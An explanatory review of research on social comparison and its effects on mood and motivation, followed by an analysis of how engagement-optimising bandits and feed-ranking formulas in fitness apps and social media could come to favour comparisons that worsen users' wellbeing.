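# Wellbeing harms of systems that optimise engagement by choosing which social comparisons users see

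## What does it mean for a system to choose a user's social comparisons?

Fitness apps, games, learning platforms and social media all show their users other people, and software usually decides which ones. Suppose a woman walks 6,000 steps in a day. Her fitness app can then show her people who walked more, people who walked less, or a mixture. The choice may change how far she walks tomorrow and how she feels about the steps she took today, and it may improve one while worsening the other. This is most concerning when a company tunes the software to keep people using it, because a comparison may hold a user's attention without doing her any good.

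For *Personalization Paradox in Behavior Change Apps* (2021), Zhu, Dallal and colleagues built an app of roughly this kind. Each day it showed the user four profiles of other walkers, drawn from one of three sets. For someone with 6,000 steps, the "downward" set would contain people with about 3,600, 4,200, 4,800 and 5,400 steps, the "upward" set people with about 6,600, 7,200, 7,800 and 8,400, and the "mixed" set people with about 4,800, 5,400, 6,600 and 7,200. Random variation of up to 2% disguised the pattern. The user could then open one profile in full and read about that person's age, job, hobbies and exercise habits. The researchers had generated these fictional profiles, though participants' comments afterwards suggest that they thought the people were real.

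The app tries to prompt social comparison, which means judging oneself by reference to other people. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed a theory of it in 1954. Noba's textbook chapter *Social Comparison* summarises his hypothesis that people compare themselves with others to satisfy a basic need for self-evaluation. He thought that people want to know whether their opinions are correct and how capable they are, because mistakes about either can do them serious harm. Some abilities are easy to measure, as when a runner times herself and compares the result with other runners' times. Poetry has no such measure, so a poet has to rely much more on what others think of the poems. A step count, like a running time, is a clear number, but 6,000 steps means little to someone who has no idea how far other people walk.

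Festinger expected people to seek out others similar to themselves. Later researchers proposed further motives, which Morina (2021) reviews in *Comparisons Inform Me Who I Am*. One proposal was that people who feel threatened look at those worse off to restore their self-esteem. Morina also points out that people don't only compare themselves with others. The walker might compare today's steps with last month's, or with the number she thinks she ought to reach. An app that shows her only her own history prompts a comparison, but not a social one.

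A comparison target (some psychologists prefer "comparison standard") is the person or group someone compares themselves with. An upward comparison is with someone better off on the trait in question, a downward comparison with someone worse off, and a lateral comparison with someone about equal. The direction depends on the trait, so a colleague who walks more than the user but sleeps worse is an upward target for steps and a downward target for sleep.

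The walker can react to an upward or a downward comparison in two ways. Psychologists call the reaction contrast when her mood or her view of herself moves away from the target, and assimilation when it moves towards the target. If she sees someone with 8,400 steps, contrast makes her feel lazy or deflated, while assimilation makes her feel more capable, because she thinks that people like her can manage 8,400. If the target has walked less than she has, contrast cheers her up, while assimilation lowers her mood or her view of herself, because she sees in the other person where she may be heading. *A Social Comparison Theory Meta-Analysis 60+ Years On* (Gerber, Wheeler and Suls, 2018), which pools six decades of studies, reports that contrast is by far the more common response in experiments.

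### Three kinds of system

An adaptive system is software that changes what it shows a user according to that user's past responses. Engineers build it to maximise a number called the reward. In commercial products, the reward often includes engagement, meaning measured use such as time spent, clicks, likes and return visits. Systems that supply comparisons differ a good deal in how many of these features they have.

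Some systems choose comparison targets deliberately. In Zhu and colleagues' app, the designers fixed the three sets of profiles, the size of the gaps and the limit of one full profile a day. They also fixed the reward, which gave equal weight to the day's steps and the change in the user's stated motivation to exercise after seeing a profile. Only the choice of set was adaptive. A multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly tries several options and learns which produces the highest reward, chose a set each day. A learning app could choose comparisons of quiz scores in the same way.

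A system can be personalised without being adaptive. Active2Gether, an earlier fitness system that Zhu and colleagues describe, asked new users in a questionnaire which direction of comparison they preferred, then showed them six targets in that direction. Different users saw different people, but the software didn't have to learn their preferences from their reactions.

A system of this sort chooses which comparisons to offer, but the user still picks one or looks away. The options offered can affect which comparison she picks. Gerber and colleagues found that people who were not under threat strongly preferred an upward target when experimenters offered them only an upward and a downward one. The preference was less distinct when a lateral target was also available. If a walker's app offers her four people who are all ahead of her, she cannot show that she would have preferred someone level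 with her.

Leaderboards and like counts display standing and leave the comparing to the user. Ranked leaderboards, along with competitive challenges, are among the most widely used social features in fitness apps. A plain leaderboard is not adaptive. It sorts everyone by steps, and a user's rank changes when she walks more, but the sorting rule doesn't. The people she can compare herself with depend on that rule and on who else is in the pool, so a user in last place sees only people above her. A like count also follows a fixed rule, since it totals the likes on each post and displays the number to others. Either display can become partly adaptive. If the software starts choosing which twenty rivals appear on a user's board, for instance, it is choosing her comparison targets.

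Showing users a rank also skews the comparison in a way that a plain list of profiles may not. Zhu and colleagues left rankings and step goals out of their app because they expected competition and winning to push people towards upward comparison and so distort the preferences they were trying to detect. A rank can also affect people without naming any rivals. Meyer, Zenses and Morina (2026), in *Social comparison threat and coping*, gave students a memory task and showed them a coloured bar that supposedly placed them among earlier participants. Light red meant that they had beaten only 20% of them, and dark green that they had beaten 80%. The feedback was false and compared the students with a group rather than with individuals, but it still changed their mood.

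Social media feeds are the least deliberate of the three. A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement selects and orders them based on what a user has clicked on, watched or liked before. The company sets the reward, and the pool is whatever other people have posted. The design need not refer to the direction of comparison at all. But posts are very often about people, their bodies, holidays, jobs and marathon times, so ranking posts also determines which people the user sees. If the walker lingers over posts by serious runners, the feed may show her more of them, leading her to make more upward comparisons without anyone having intended it. Zhu and colleagues describe a related problem with a film service. Its software wrongly concludes that a viewer likes only science fiction and offers her little else, and her viewing then appears to confirm the mistake.

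People do not always compare themselves with those they see, and Morina criticises studies that assume exposure to social information always leads to comparison. A person can scroll past fifty athletes while thinking about something else. This distinction matters most for feeds, because counts of the posts a feed delivers measure opportunities for comparison and may overstate how often people compare themselves.

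These differences affect what a study can show. An experiment such as Meyer and colleagues' tests how comparative feedback affects people, with no adaptive system involved. A study that takes people off a social media platform tests the combined effect of everything on it, including news, messages and lost time. To isolate the effect of adaptive choice, researchers have to vary only the rule that selects the comparison targets. Zhu and colleagues came close to this. All their participants saw the three sets at random for the first nine days, and then the bandit chose the sets for one group while the other kept seeing random ones. Such designs are rare, and researchers know far more about comparison in general than about software that learns which comparisons to show.

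### Better at what, worse at what?

Whether a chosen comparison helped or harmed the walker depends on what one measures, and studies often run together outcomes that can come apart.

Behaviour is what the walker does, such as the steps she takes or whether she opens the app again. Motivation is how much she wants to do it. Zhu and colleagues measured this by asking people to rate their current motivation to exercise from 1 to 5 before and after they looked at a profile. Affect is momentary feeling, pleasant or unpleasant. *Associations between youth's daily social media use and well-being* had young people rate seven feelings each day, including "content" and "miserable". Self-evaluation is what a person believes about her own abilities or worth. It can change without much feeling, as when the walker calmly revises her opinion of her fitness.

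A diagnosis of mental illness requires a clinical assessment, not just a low mood after scrolling or a high score on a questionnaire. Many studies use screening tools such as the PHQ-9, which asks about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. A score of 10 or more suggests depression that warrants further assessment. Evidence that a feed lowers mood for an evening therefore does not show that it causes depression, although repeated bad evenings might conceivably be one way it does.

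A comparison can improve one outcome while worsening another. In *Prepare to Compare*, Diel, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) asked 349 people to focus on upward comparisons on some days and downward ones on others. Upward comparisons left them more motivated to improve but in a worse mood. Despite the added motivation, they felt by the end of those days that they had made less progress toward their goals.

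In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, students who saw their bar sink to light red reported more negative feeling than before, and they cared less about improving at similar tasks than students whose bar had risen to light green. Their accuracy also fell behind once the two groups' feedback diverged. Yet when the researchers offered everyone a second, shorter round, 76% of the students with the discouraging feedback took it, compared with 65% of the others. That gap is small enough to be chance, and the extra round lasted under a minute. Still, a system that counted only return visits would not have detected that the discouraging feedback made people feel worse, and might have come to favour it.

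A better reward does not remove the problem. Zhu and colleagues' blend of steps and motivation is much closer to the user's interests than clicks are, but it contains no measure of affect, and their study did not collect one. They note that a successful downward comparison might be expected to improve mood rather than performance. Such a benefit would not have affected their bandit's reward unless it also showed up in steps or motivation.

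Researchers sometimes add to the confusion by using one outcome as a stand-in for another. Morina notes that some studies measure mood or self-esteem and infer from it whether contrast or assimilation occurred, although a single comparison can affect mood and self-esteem differently. A person may also feel better after seeing a successful friend because she takes pride in the friend's success, but her better mood is weak evidence of how she now rates herself.

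### How to read an effect size

Steps, five-point ratings and questionnaire totals have no common unit. A standardised effect size gets round this by dividing the difference between two groups by the ordinary spread of scores within them. The usual version, Cohen's *d*, is

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation is, loosely, how far a typical individual sits from the group's average.

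Meyer and colleagues asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how important it was to them to improve on similar tasks in future. The group given milder feedback averaged 4.11, and the group given harsher feedback averaged 2.27. The standard deviation within each group was about 1.39, so the averages differed by about 1.3 standard deviations (the published *d*, calculated from unrounded data, is 1.33). If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the milder group would give a higher rating than one from the harsher group about 83% of the time. That figure would be 50% with no effect and 53% with a *d* of 0.1. The effect is therefore very large, but it was measured with a single question minutes after the feedback.

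The sign of an effect size can confuse readers because it depends on which mean the researchers subtracted from the other. In Gerber and colleagues' meta-analysis, a negative number means contrast. Many studies also report correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and look smaller than they are to a reader used to *d*. If two groups are equal in size, a correlation of 0.2 between group membership and an outcome corresponds to a *d* of about 0.4.

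An effect size is also an average over people, so it can hide large effects on a few of them. If 50 of a feed's 1,000 users drop by one standard deviation on a measure of wellbeing and the other 950 are unaffected, the average drop is 0.05 standard deviations, which most readers would dismiss. Yet a drop of one standard deviation takes a person from the middle of the population to about the 16th percentile, and on a feed with ten million users, the same proportions would mean half a million such people. An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. In experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour, *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) found that publicly recognising people's performance encouraged the behaviour, but that high performers gained significantly from the attention while low performers lost.

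A small average effect doesn't always hide a badly affected minority, since the same 0.05 would appear if all 1,000 users got very slightly worse. Telling the two apart takes repeated measurements of the same people, or comparisons between groups that the researchers named in advance, and usually far larger samples than psychology experiments have. With 129 students, Meyer and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.5 and would almost certainly have missed an effect a tenth of that size. The sample also has to include the people most at risk. As a safety measure, the same study excluded anyone who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, reported suicidal thoughts on it or was in treatment for depression, so its averages leave out some of the users whom an unflattering comparison might affect most.

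## What do comparisons do to mood and motivation?

When people can compare themselves with someone better off or someone worse off, they usually choose the better-off person and usually feel worse as a result. Gerber and colleagues reached these conclusions by pooling two kinds of experiment. In selection studies, researchers offer people a choice of comparison targets and record which one they choose. In reaction studies, researchers supply the target and measure how it affects people's mood or their opinion of their own abilities.

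The selection studies went against the old proposal that people who feel threatened compare themselves with people worse off to restore their self-esteem. Gerber and colleagues found no evidence that such downward comparison was the dominant choice, even under threat. People who weren't threatened preferred to compare upward, and that finding showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results more often than dull ones.

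In the reaction studies, contrast was strongest when experimenters varied the participant's own standing relative to others. The estimates ranged from −0.65 to −0.75 for ratings of ability and from −0.65 to −0.83 for affect, depending on how the researchers corrected for publication bias. At −0.7, a person who has just compared badly would report a lower mood than one who has just compared well about 69% of the time.

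Few of these experiments included a group that made no comparison. Without one, a difference between people who compared themselves upward and people who compared themselves downward could mean that upward comparison hurts, that downward comparison helps, or both. The experiments that did include such a group suggest that both happen, to about the same degree.

Assimilation, the opposite reaction, is hard to produce. Gerber and colleagues found that even prompting people to think about what they share with the person they compare themselves with encouraged it only very weakly.

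Gerber and colleagues leave open why people keep comparing themselves with those who are doing better. One explanation they have suggested is that people don't expect to be disappointed. Most people think they are better than average, so they may look at a successful person expecting to confirm that they are nearly as good, and then discover that they aren't. If that is right, a person's choosing a comparison is poor evidence that it will do her good.

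The preference for upward comparison is harder to find outside the laboratory. For *Pushing, Coasting, Disengaging*, Diel, Grelle and Hofmann (2021) sent 454 German adults five prompts a day for five days and collected descriptions of 5,516 comparisons. About 41% were upward, 42% downward and 16% lateral. People in daily life often don't choose whom they run into, which may explain part of the difference from laboratory results. The diary results do match what Gerber and colleagues found about threat, though. People reported more upward comparisons after a misfortune and more downward ones after a piece of luck.

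### Better-off people on social media

Most of the experiments that Gerber and colleagues pooled did not involve screens. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure* (McComb, Vanman and Tobin, 2023) covers social media specifically. It includes only randomised experiments in which one group saw people likely to seem better off, or simply used social media, while another group saw worse-off people or neutral content. The analysis covers 48 articles, with 7,679 participants and 118 effect sizes. Effects are measured with Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a small correction for sample size. A negative value means that the first group fared worse.

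| Outcome | Pooled effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | −0.24 | −0.29 to −0.19 |
| Body image | −0.31 | −0.41 to −0.22 |
| Self-esteem | −0.21 | −0.31 to −0.10 |
| Mental health | −0.21 | −0.34 to −0.09 |
| Subjective wellbeing | −0.19 | −0.27 to −0.11 |

The confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. An effect of −0.24 means a randomly chosen person from the upward group would score worse than one from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the posts made no difference. "Mental health" here means how depressed or anxious people felt at that moment, and the researchers excluded studies of clinical populations.

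These effects are about a third the size of the largest ones in Gerber and colleagues' analysis. One likely reason is that a laboratory experimenter can tell a participant that she did worse than someone else, whereas a participant who looks at a stranger's holiday photos may not compare herself with the stranger. McComb and colleagues included only studies whose authors attributed the results to social comparison, but did not examine how often participants compared themselves or in which direction. They also write that Gerber and colleagues found no significant effect on affect or self-esteem, but the claim about affect is hard to reconcile with the estimates in Gerber and colleagues' abstract. The effect on mood may depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the comparison.

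McComb and colleagues found that upward comparison had an effect of −0.16 when the control group saw downward targets and −0.27 when it saw neutral content. This is surprising, because if looking up hurts and looking down helps, the gap should be wider with downward targets. Perhaps seeing worse-off people on social media doesn't cheer anyone up, or perhaps any comparison there does some harm. But the two figures come from different sets of experiments, which may differ in other ways, and the difference between them only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04).

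McComb and colleagues also compared experiments that showed participants posts chosen and tested in advance for being enviable with a smaller number that asked participants to use their own accounts as normal. They detected no difference in effect between the two. An ordinary feed may supply about as much upward comparison as posts picked by a researcher, although other parts of ordinary browsing could also contribute to the effect.

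The pooled figure may be too large. Small studies tended to report bigger effects, as one would expect if small studies with null results had gone unpublished. One standard test for this was positive and another was negative. When McComb and colleagues added estimates for the nine studies that seemed to be missing, the pooled figure shrank from −0.24 to −0.18.

The samples were also narrow. Three quarters of the participants were women, the average age was 22, and most lived in the United States or Australia. McComb and colleagues found no difference by age or sex, but with so few men, teenagers and older people they could easily have missed one. They also had too little data to test whether people with a stronger general tendency to compare themselves with others, known as comparison orientation, reacted more. Most exposures were very short, so the experiments don't show whether a small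 drop in mood fades within hours or builds up over a year of daily use.

### When a better target inspires

Comparison with someone better off sometimes does people good, and the best-known account of when it does comes from Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda. In 1997 they had future teachers read about either a highly successful teacher or a highly successful accountant. The teacher inspired them, and the accountant had no effect. Lockwood (1998), in *How Do People Respond to Role Models?*, took this as evidence that similarity determines whether someone is relevant as a comparison at all. People who see no connection between themselves and a star will not compare themselves with the star, so they will be neither inspired nor discouraged.

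How a user reacts to a comparison depends on attainability as well as similarity, meaning whether she thinks she could get where the other person is. Lockwood separated the two in two further experiments, which gave participants a role model from a different career. Some participants' role model had overcome poor university grades, an obstacle they could recognise from their own lives. Participants with low self-esteem responded more strongly to this person than to one who had faced no such obstacle, but they responded badly. They were less likely to believe that they could match the role model's success, and they saw themselves more negatively. Participants with high self-esteem thought the success was within reach and saw themselves more positively.

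Lockwood's result suggests that a story of early struggle can make a high achiever seem more relevant without making the achievement seem more attainable. When that happens, the story hurts the people a designer might expect it to encourage. The second experiment found the same difference by self-esteem. Its role model was either a Black person who had overcome discrimination or a White person who had not faced it, and White participants responded more strongly to the Black role model.

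Later work on careers supports the point about attainability. Gartzia and colleagues (2021) found that role models raised people's sense of their own chances of success, and with it their motivation and goals, only when they saw the role models as attainable.

Buunk and Ybema (1997), in *Social comparison and occupational stress*, combine these reactions in the identification-contrast model, using "identification" to mean assimilation. They argue that a person's reaction depends on whether she attends to what she shares with the target or to what separates them. They also claim that people generally try to identify with those doing better and contrast themselves with those doing worse, because both make them feel good.

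If people try to do this, Gerber and colleagues' results imply that they often fail, at least when they compare upward. People also don't seem to have one fixed way of reacting. *Selection of and Response to Physical Activity–Based Social Comparisons*, a set of daily studies of exercise, cites evidence that identification and contrast differ between people and also fluctuate within them, so the same fast walker might encourage someone one day and depress her another day.

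People in trouble can also benefit from comparing themselves with someone who is doing better. In *Affect and identification in social comparison after loss of work*, Ybema, Buunk and Heesink studied 172 people who had just lost their jobs in a mass dismissal. Each read part of an invented interview, presented as real, with someone who had been through the same thing. Those who read about a person doing well felt better than those who read about a person doing badly. This randomised experiment found the opposite of most of those in the meta-analyses. The result fits the idea of attainability, because the person in the interview shared the reader's misfortune and was doing well at something the reader might also manage, such as coping or finding support. Equally, reading about someone doing badly may have made people expect to do badly themselves.

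### How far ahead is too far?

So far, "upward" has covered everyone from a neighbour who walks an extra ten minutes to an Olympic athlete. Diel's diary study examined how effort changes with the size of the gap between a person and whoever she compares herself with. It draws on a theory that describes goal pursuit as a loop, in which a person measures herself against a standard, acts to close the gap and checks again. The standard is usually private, such as a target weight, but Diel proposes that another person can serve just as well.

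The theory predicts that a walker's response depends on how far ahead or behind the other person is. If the other person is moderately ahead, the walker tries harder to close the gap, which Diel calls pushing. If the other person is behind, the walker has already passed the standard and can ease off, which is coasting. If the other person is very far ahead, closing the gap looks hopeless and the walker gives up, or disengages. The gap that motivates most is somewhere between pushing and giving up.

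Participants rated the other person on an eleven-point scale running from "extremely" worse, through "similar", to "extremely" better. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how motivated they were to improve themselves, how far they could rest on what they had achieved and how much they wanted to give up. Let *x* be the gap, from −5 for someone extremely worse to +5 for someone extremely better. The curve that Diel fitted to motivation was approximately

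motivation = baseline + 0.12*x* + 0.03*x*² − 0.001*x*³ − 0.002*x*⁴.

This gives a rise of about 0.15 points over the baseline for a target one step better than oneself, and about 0.44 for a target three steps better, which participants labelled "a lot" better. Beyond that, the fourth-power term outweighs the others and the curve turns down. The peak is near three steps, but its exact position is uncertain because the coefficients are rounded. The effort people said they intended to invest followed almost the same curve. The wish to give up rose as the gap grew, and faster towards the extreme. When the other person was doing worse than they were, people felt more able to rest on what they had achieved as the gap widened.

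Diel's curve peaks at a larger gap than a cautious designer might guess, but the size of that gap is a matter of impression. "A lot better" doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps or quiz marks, so a designer can't use the curve to decide whether an app should show someone with 6,000 steps a person with 7,000 or one with 9,000.

The shape of the curve depended on how much control people felt they had over an area and how much it mattered to them. People who felt in control, as many do with exercise and few do with inherited wealth, were more motivated by upward targets and less inclined to give up when the target was extreme. When an area mattered a great deal to people, as running does to a keen amateur, upward targets also motivated them more, but extreme ones made them more inclined to give up.

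Diel also asked whether people had sought out each comparison or been confronted with it, which is relevant to software that shows users comparisons they didn't ask for. How the comparison arose made no clear difference to motivation. People may have been less likely to give up after an extreme comparison if they had sought it out, but the evidence was weak.

Giving up on a goal isn't always harmful. Several theories of motivation treat it as useful because it frees time and attention for goals a person can reach. Someone who stops trying to match a professional athlete and takes up gardening may be better off. The harm is clearer if that person stops all exercise, even walking.

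These are correlations within people's lives. Diel did not assign anyone a person to compare themselves with, so people may rate a rival as hopelessly far ahead because they already feel like giving up. The strength of the data is their range. The comparisons covered work and study (24%), sport (11%), looks (8%) and much else, whereas most of the experiments that McComb and colleagues pooled were about appearance.

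### Trying harder while feeling worse

In Diel's diaries, mood kept getting worse as the other person got better, without the turning point seen in motivation. With each step up the comparison scale, negative feeling rose by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale, positive feeling fell by 0.24, and self-esteem and pride also fell. People who had stopped trying to catch up with an extreme target still felt bad about the comparison.

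No single comparison gave people both the most motivation and the best mood. Up to the peak of the motivation curve, more impressive targets increase motivation but worsen mood. Past the peak, mood keeps falling and motivation falls too. With downward targets, people feel better but try less.

Self-regulation theory explains this by treating the bad feeling as part of the feedback loop that regulates effort. Falling short of a standard feels unpleasant, which a person takes as a sign that she needs to try harder. Getting ahead of it feels pleasant, which she takes as a sign that she can relax for now. On this view, a system that removed all the discomfort from upward comparison might also remove some of the motivation.

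Psychologists distinguish benign envy, the wish to have what another person has, from malicious envy, which includes resentment of that person for having it. Diel, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Dynamics of Social Comparisons*, analysed 2,976 everyday comparisons. They found that benign envy, which they class as an unpleasant emotion, peaked when the other person was moderately ahead and was associated with greater effort. Malicious envy grew when the other person was extremely far ahead and was associated with giving up. Happiness for the other person also peaked at moderate gaps and was associated with greater effort, so the motivating comparisons were not unpleasant in every respect.

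The strongest evidence that comparison causes both effects comes from *Prepare to Compare*, in which Diel and colleagues instructed people on how to compare themselves with others. Participants reported 8,137 comparisons over six days, some with no instruction, some with an upward focus and some with a downward one. On downward days, people were less motivated but happier, and by evening they felt they had made more progress towards their goals. These effects were the opposite of those on the upward days described earlier.

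That last result counts against defending unpleasant comparisons on the grounds that they get results, but the participants were judging their own progress. Someone who has spent a day looking at people ahead of her may have done as much as usual and judged it by a higher standard. An objective measure, such as step counts or pages written, would show whether she achieved less or only felt that she had. If she did achieve less, the extra motivation was of little use; otherwise, the comparison may have worked but made the work less satisfying.

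### Does comparison lower mood, or does low mood prompt comparison?

Most studies outside the laboratory can't show whether comparison harms mental health or poor mental health changes how people compare themselves. Depression, for example, may lead people to compare themselves more, or more harshly. *Unraveling Social Comparison in Mental Health* reviews 72 studies of people with mental disorders and reports a strong correlation between social comparison and mental health, but a lack of research on how each affects the other over time.

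Diary studies can partly show whether comparison or mood changes first. Researchers ask people several times a day how much they have compared themselves with others and how they feel, then test whether more comparison than usual at one prompt predicts a change in mood at the next, and whether mood predicts comparison. Tibber, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic social comparisons in online and offline contexts*, describe two earlier studies of this kind. Faelens and colleagues followed people for two weeks and found that online comparison was associated with insecurity at the same moment. Over the following two hours, insecurity predicted later comparison, but not the reverse. In 2025, Tibber's group reported on 100 Chinese undergraduates. Online comparisons with better-off people were associated with lower self-esteem at the time, but predicted better mood at the next prompt.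 Face-to-face comparisons were associated with poorer wellbeing throughout.

The 2026 study prompted 114 Chinese undergraduates five times a day for 21 days and gathered 10,277 responses. This time the researchers asked what the comparisons were about. They called comparisons "extrinsic" if they were with people who were richer, more attractive or more famous, and "intrinsic" if they were with people who had closer relationships, helped others more or had more say over their own lives. The researchers had predicted that the extrinsic comparisons would be the harmful ones.

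Online extrinsic comparisons were not linked to wellbeing at the same prompt, but they predicted slightly more positive affect and slightly less loneliness at the next one. Online intrinsic comparisons predicted no change in wellbeing. Negative affect predicted more of every type of comparison later on, both online and offline.

The apparent benefit is tiny and may be due to chance. The two favourable links had a strength of about 0.03, compared with 0.25 for the link between positive affect at one prompt and at the next. The model's ten variables also allowed 90 possible links from one variable to another, and four or five of those would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The *p*-values for the two favourable links were not far below that threshold (0.016 and 0.028). The evidence for links from negative affect to later comparison was stronger, and it agrees with what Faelens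 and colleagues found.

Tibber and colleagues suggest that a comparison may hurt automatically at first, and that the person then recovers more slowly as she finds something encouraging in what she saw. They also suggest that in China, wanting money may partly reflect a duty to support one's family, which could make comparison with a richer person more welcome there than elsewhere. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet. The questionnaire measured how much students had compared themselves with better-off people, but not whether they had felt inspired or diminished.

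That omission is common. In *Social Media Use, Upward State Social Comparison, and Psychological Well-Being*, Yu identifies several problems in how researchers measure upward comparison on social media, and develops a questionnaire that scores assimilation and contrast separately. Without such a measure, the two reactions can cancel out in the average. This may help explain why some results seem to conflict. McComb and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 Dutch 14- and 15-year-olds who reported more positive than negative emotions when they compared themselves with others on social media, although the pooled experiments suggest the opposite.

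The experiments and the diaries measure different stretches of time, so they don't strictly contradict each other. In the experiments, randomised exposure to better-off people lowers mood slightly, on average, within minutes. In the diaries, which track the next few hours, low mood leads to comparison more reliably than comparison leads to low mood. If both effects were strong, they would create a spiral in which low mood prompts upward comparisons that lower mood further. The two Chinese studies were well placed to detect such a spiral in online comparisons, but in both of them mood tended, if anything, to improve after these comparisons.

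## Why might optimising for engagement select harmful comparisons?

If the reward is engagement, a comparison that lowers a user's mood counts as a failure only if it also makes her engage less. How much this matters depends on how the software chooses comparisons, and the simplest method is the multi-armed bandit.

### How a bandit learns

The "bandit" is a slot machine, and a gambler with a limited number of coins faces a row of them without knowing which pays best. In an app, each machine, or "arm", is something the software could show, such as upward, mixed or downward comparison targets. In the most common version of the problem, as Gray, Zhu and Ontañón explain in *Multiplayer Modeling via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), each arm gives random rewards from a fixed distribution, and the software can learn about an arm only by trying it. Their bandit chooses comparisons between virtual players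 in a simulated exercise game. They mention time spent playing as one thing such software might maximise.

The software keeps an estimate of what each arm pays. Every time it tries an arm, it moves that arm's estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just seen:

new estimate = old estimate + (latest reward − old estimate) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of times it has tried the arm, counting the latest. Suppose the reward is minutes of use, and the app has shown a walker upward targets on four days, when she stayed for 11 minutes on average. On the fifth such day she stays for 16. The estimate rises by (16 − 11)/5, or 1 minute, to 12. This is just a running average, worked out one day at a time.

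The software then has to decide what to show tomorrow. It can exploit, by picking the arm with the highest estimate, or explore, by trying another arm to learn more about it. A system that only exploits can get stuck on one arm. If the walker happened to be busy on her first day with upward targets and stayed for 5 minutes, but stayed for 15 on her first day with downward targets, the app would keep showing her downward targets. It would try upward targets again only if the average for downward targets fell below 5 minutes, which might never happen.

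Gray and colleagues use a standard remedy called epsilon-greedy. The software picks at random among the lower-scoring arms on a fixed share of occasions, say 10%, and otherwise picks the arm that looks best. This wastes some days on arms that have already done badly many times. Another common rule, the upper confidence bound, explores more selectively by adding a bonus to each estimate. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gives the bonus as √(*C*/*n*), where *C* sets how much the software explores and *n* is the number of times it has tried the arm. With *C* at 36, an arm that has averaged 12 minutes over 36 tries scores 12 + 1 = 13, and one that has averaged 9 minutes over four tries scores 9 + 3 = 12, so the software picks the 12-minute arm. If it had tried the 9-minute arm only once, that arm would score 9 + 6 = 15 and be picked instead.

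### A bandit that counts minutes

The following invented numbers describe how long a user stays on an average day with each set of targets and how her mood changes on a rating scale.

| Targets shown | Minutes of use | Change in mood |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | 12 | −0.3 |
| Mixed | 10 | 0 |
| Downward | 9 | +0.1 |

A bandit rewarded for minutes of use will end up mostly showing upward targets. With epsilon-greedy and 10% exploration, the user eventually sees upward targets on 90% of days and each of the others on 5%. She averages 11.75 minutes a day and a mood change of −0.265. If the app had picked targets at random, she would have averaged 10.3 minutes and −0.07. The bandit has therefore increased her use by about 14% and made the effect on her mood nearly four times as bad.

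The bandit doesn't use the right-hand column of the table. If upward targets improved her mood by 0.3 instead, it would behave in exactly the same way, and its designers could present it as a success for wellbeing. Rewarding minutes does harm when the comparisons that keep people longest also make them feel worse, which depends on how people respond to comparisons. There is some reason to suspect this happens, since people who can choose their targets tend to choose upward ones and feel worse afterwards. But choosing a target in a laboratory isn't the same as spending longer in an app, so the pattern in the table remains a guess.

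The bandit takes longer to settle when a user's daily minutes vary more. If this user's minutes typically differed from her averages by 6, then after ten days of upward targets and ten of mixed targets, the estimated difference between them would typically be off by about 2.7 minutes. That is more than the true difference of 2, so learning about one person could take months. A company that pooled 100,000 users could detect the difference in a day, but it would then apply the average person's pattern to everyone, including people who neither stay longer nor enjoy it more when shown upward targets.

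A bandit of this kind also has no way to connect a comparison with its effects on later days. If Monday's comparison earns a high reward but discourages the user so much that she doesn't open the app on Thursday, the bandit shows her nothing on Thursday and, unless the designers count missed days as zeros, records nothing for that day.

### How a feed ranks posts

A feed chooses among far too many posts to try each of them on each user, so it relies on prediction. For *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) brought together 18 people, most of them with experience at large platforms, to pool what they knew about ranking. They describe the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a weighted sum:

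score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post, and the company sets the weights. The full formula often has hundreds more terms and adjustments.

According to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), X, formerly Twitter, released the working weights of its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026. In *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, JOPR counts about sixty predictions for each post. A predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the link 20, while each predicted second of viewing added 0.004. A predicted report to moderators had a weight of −234.

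These weights can put a post first even if the user is less likely to say she likes it. Suppose our walker follows a runner who has posted a photograph of a marathon medal and a neighbour who has posted one of a muddy dog walk. The probabilities are invented. She has a 10% chance of liking the medal, a 1% chance of replying to it, and will probably look at it for 20 seconds, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.18. She is twice as likely to like the dog walk and equally likely to reply, but will probably look at it for only 5 seconds. It scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17 and ranks below the medal because of the shorter viewing time.

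A higher reply weight would reverse the order. X raised that weight from 5 to 20 for some original posts by people who follow each other. If the neighbour followed the walker back and the runner didn't, the dog walk could score 0.32. X presumably made the change to encourage conversation, but it also moves acquaintances up the feed. They may be closer to the user's own level than the accounts she admires from a distance.

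The company also changes the weights often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code, the X user Mick gives the weight on a predicted tap of "not interested" as −43.2 in August and −55.72 by early December. Negative weights like this could in principle protect users from comparisons that hurt, but only if users tap something, and few do. Cunningham and colleagues report a Facebook analysis that found people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. A walker who feels deflated by a medal may also not want to hide it, or may think hiding it would be petty.

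### A tilt that nobody intended

A weighted sum like this will fill a feed with more upward comparisons if posts by people who are richer, fitter or more admired than the user tend to attract more engagement. The size of this effect can be calculated.

Suppose, again as an invented example, that a post's predicted engagement has a correlation of 0.3 with the poster's standing on some trait, such as fitness, and that the two together follow a bell-curve pattern. The top tenth of posts by predicted engagement average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on that measure. Because the correlation is 0.3, the people who posted them average 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53 standard deviations above the mean in fitness.

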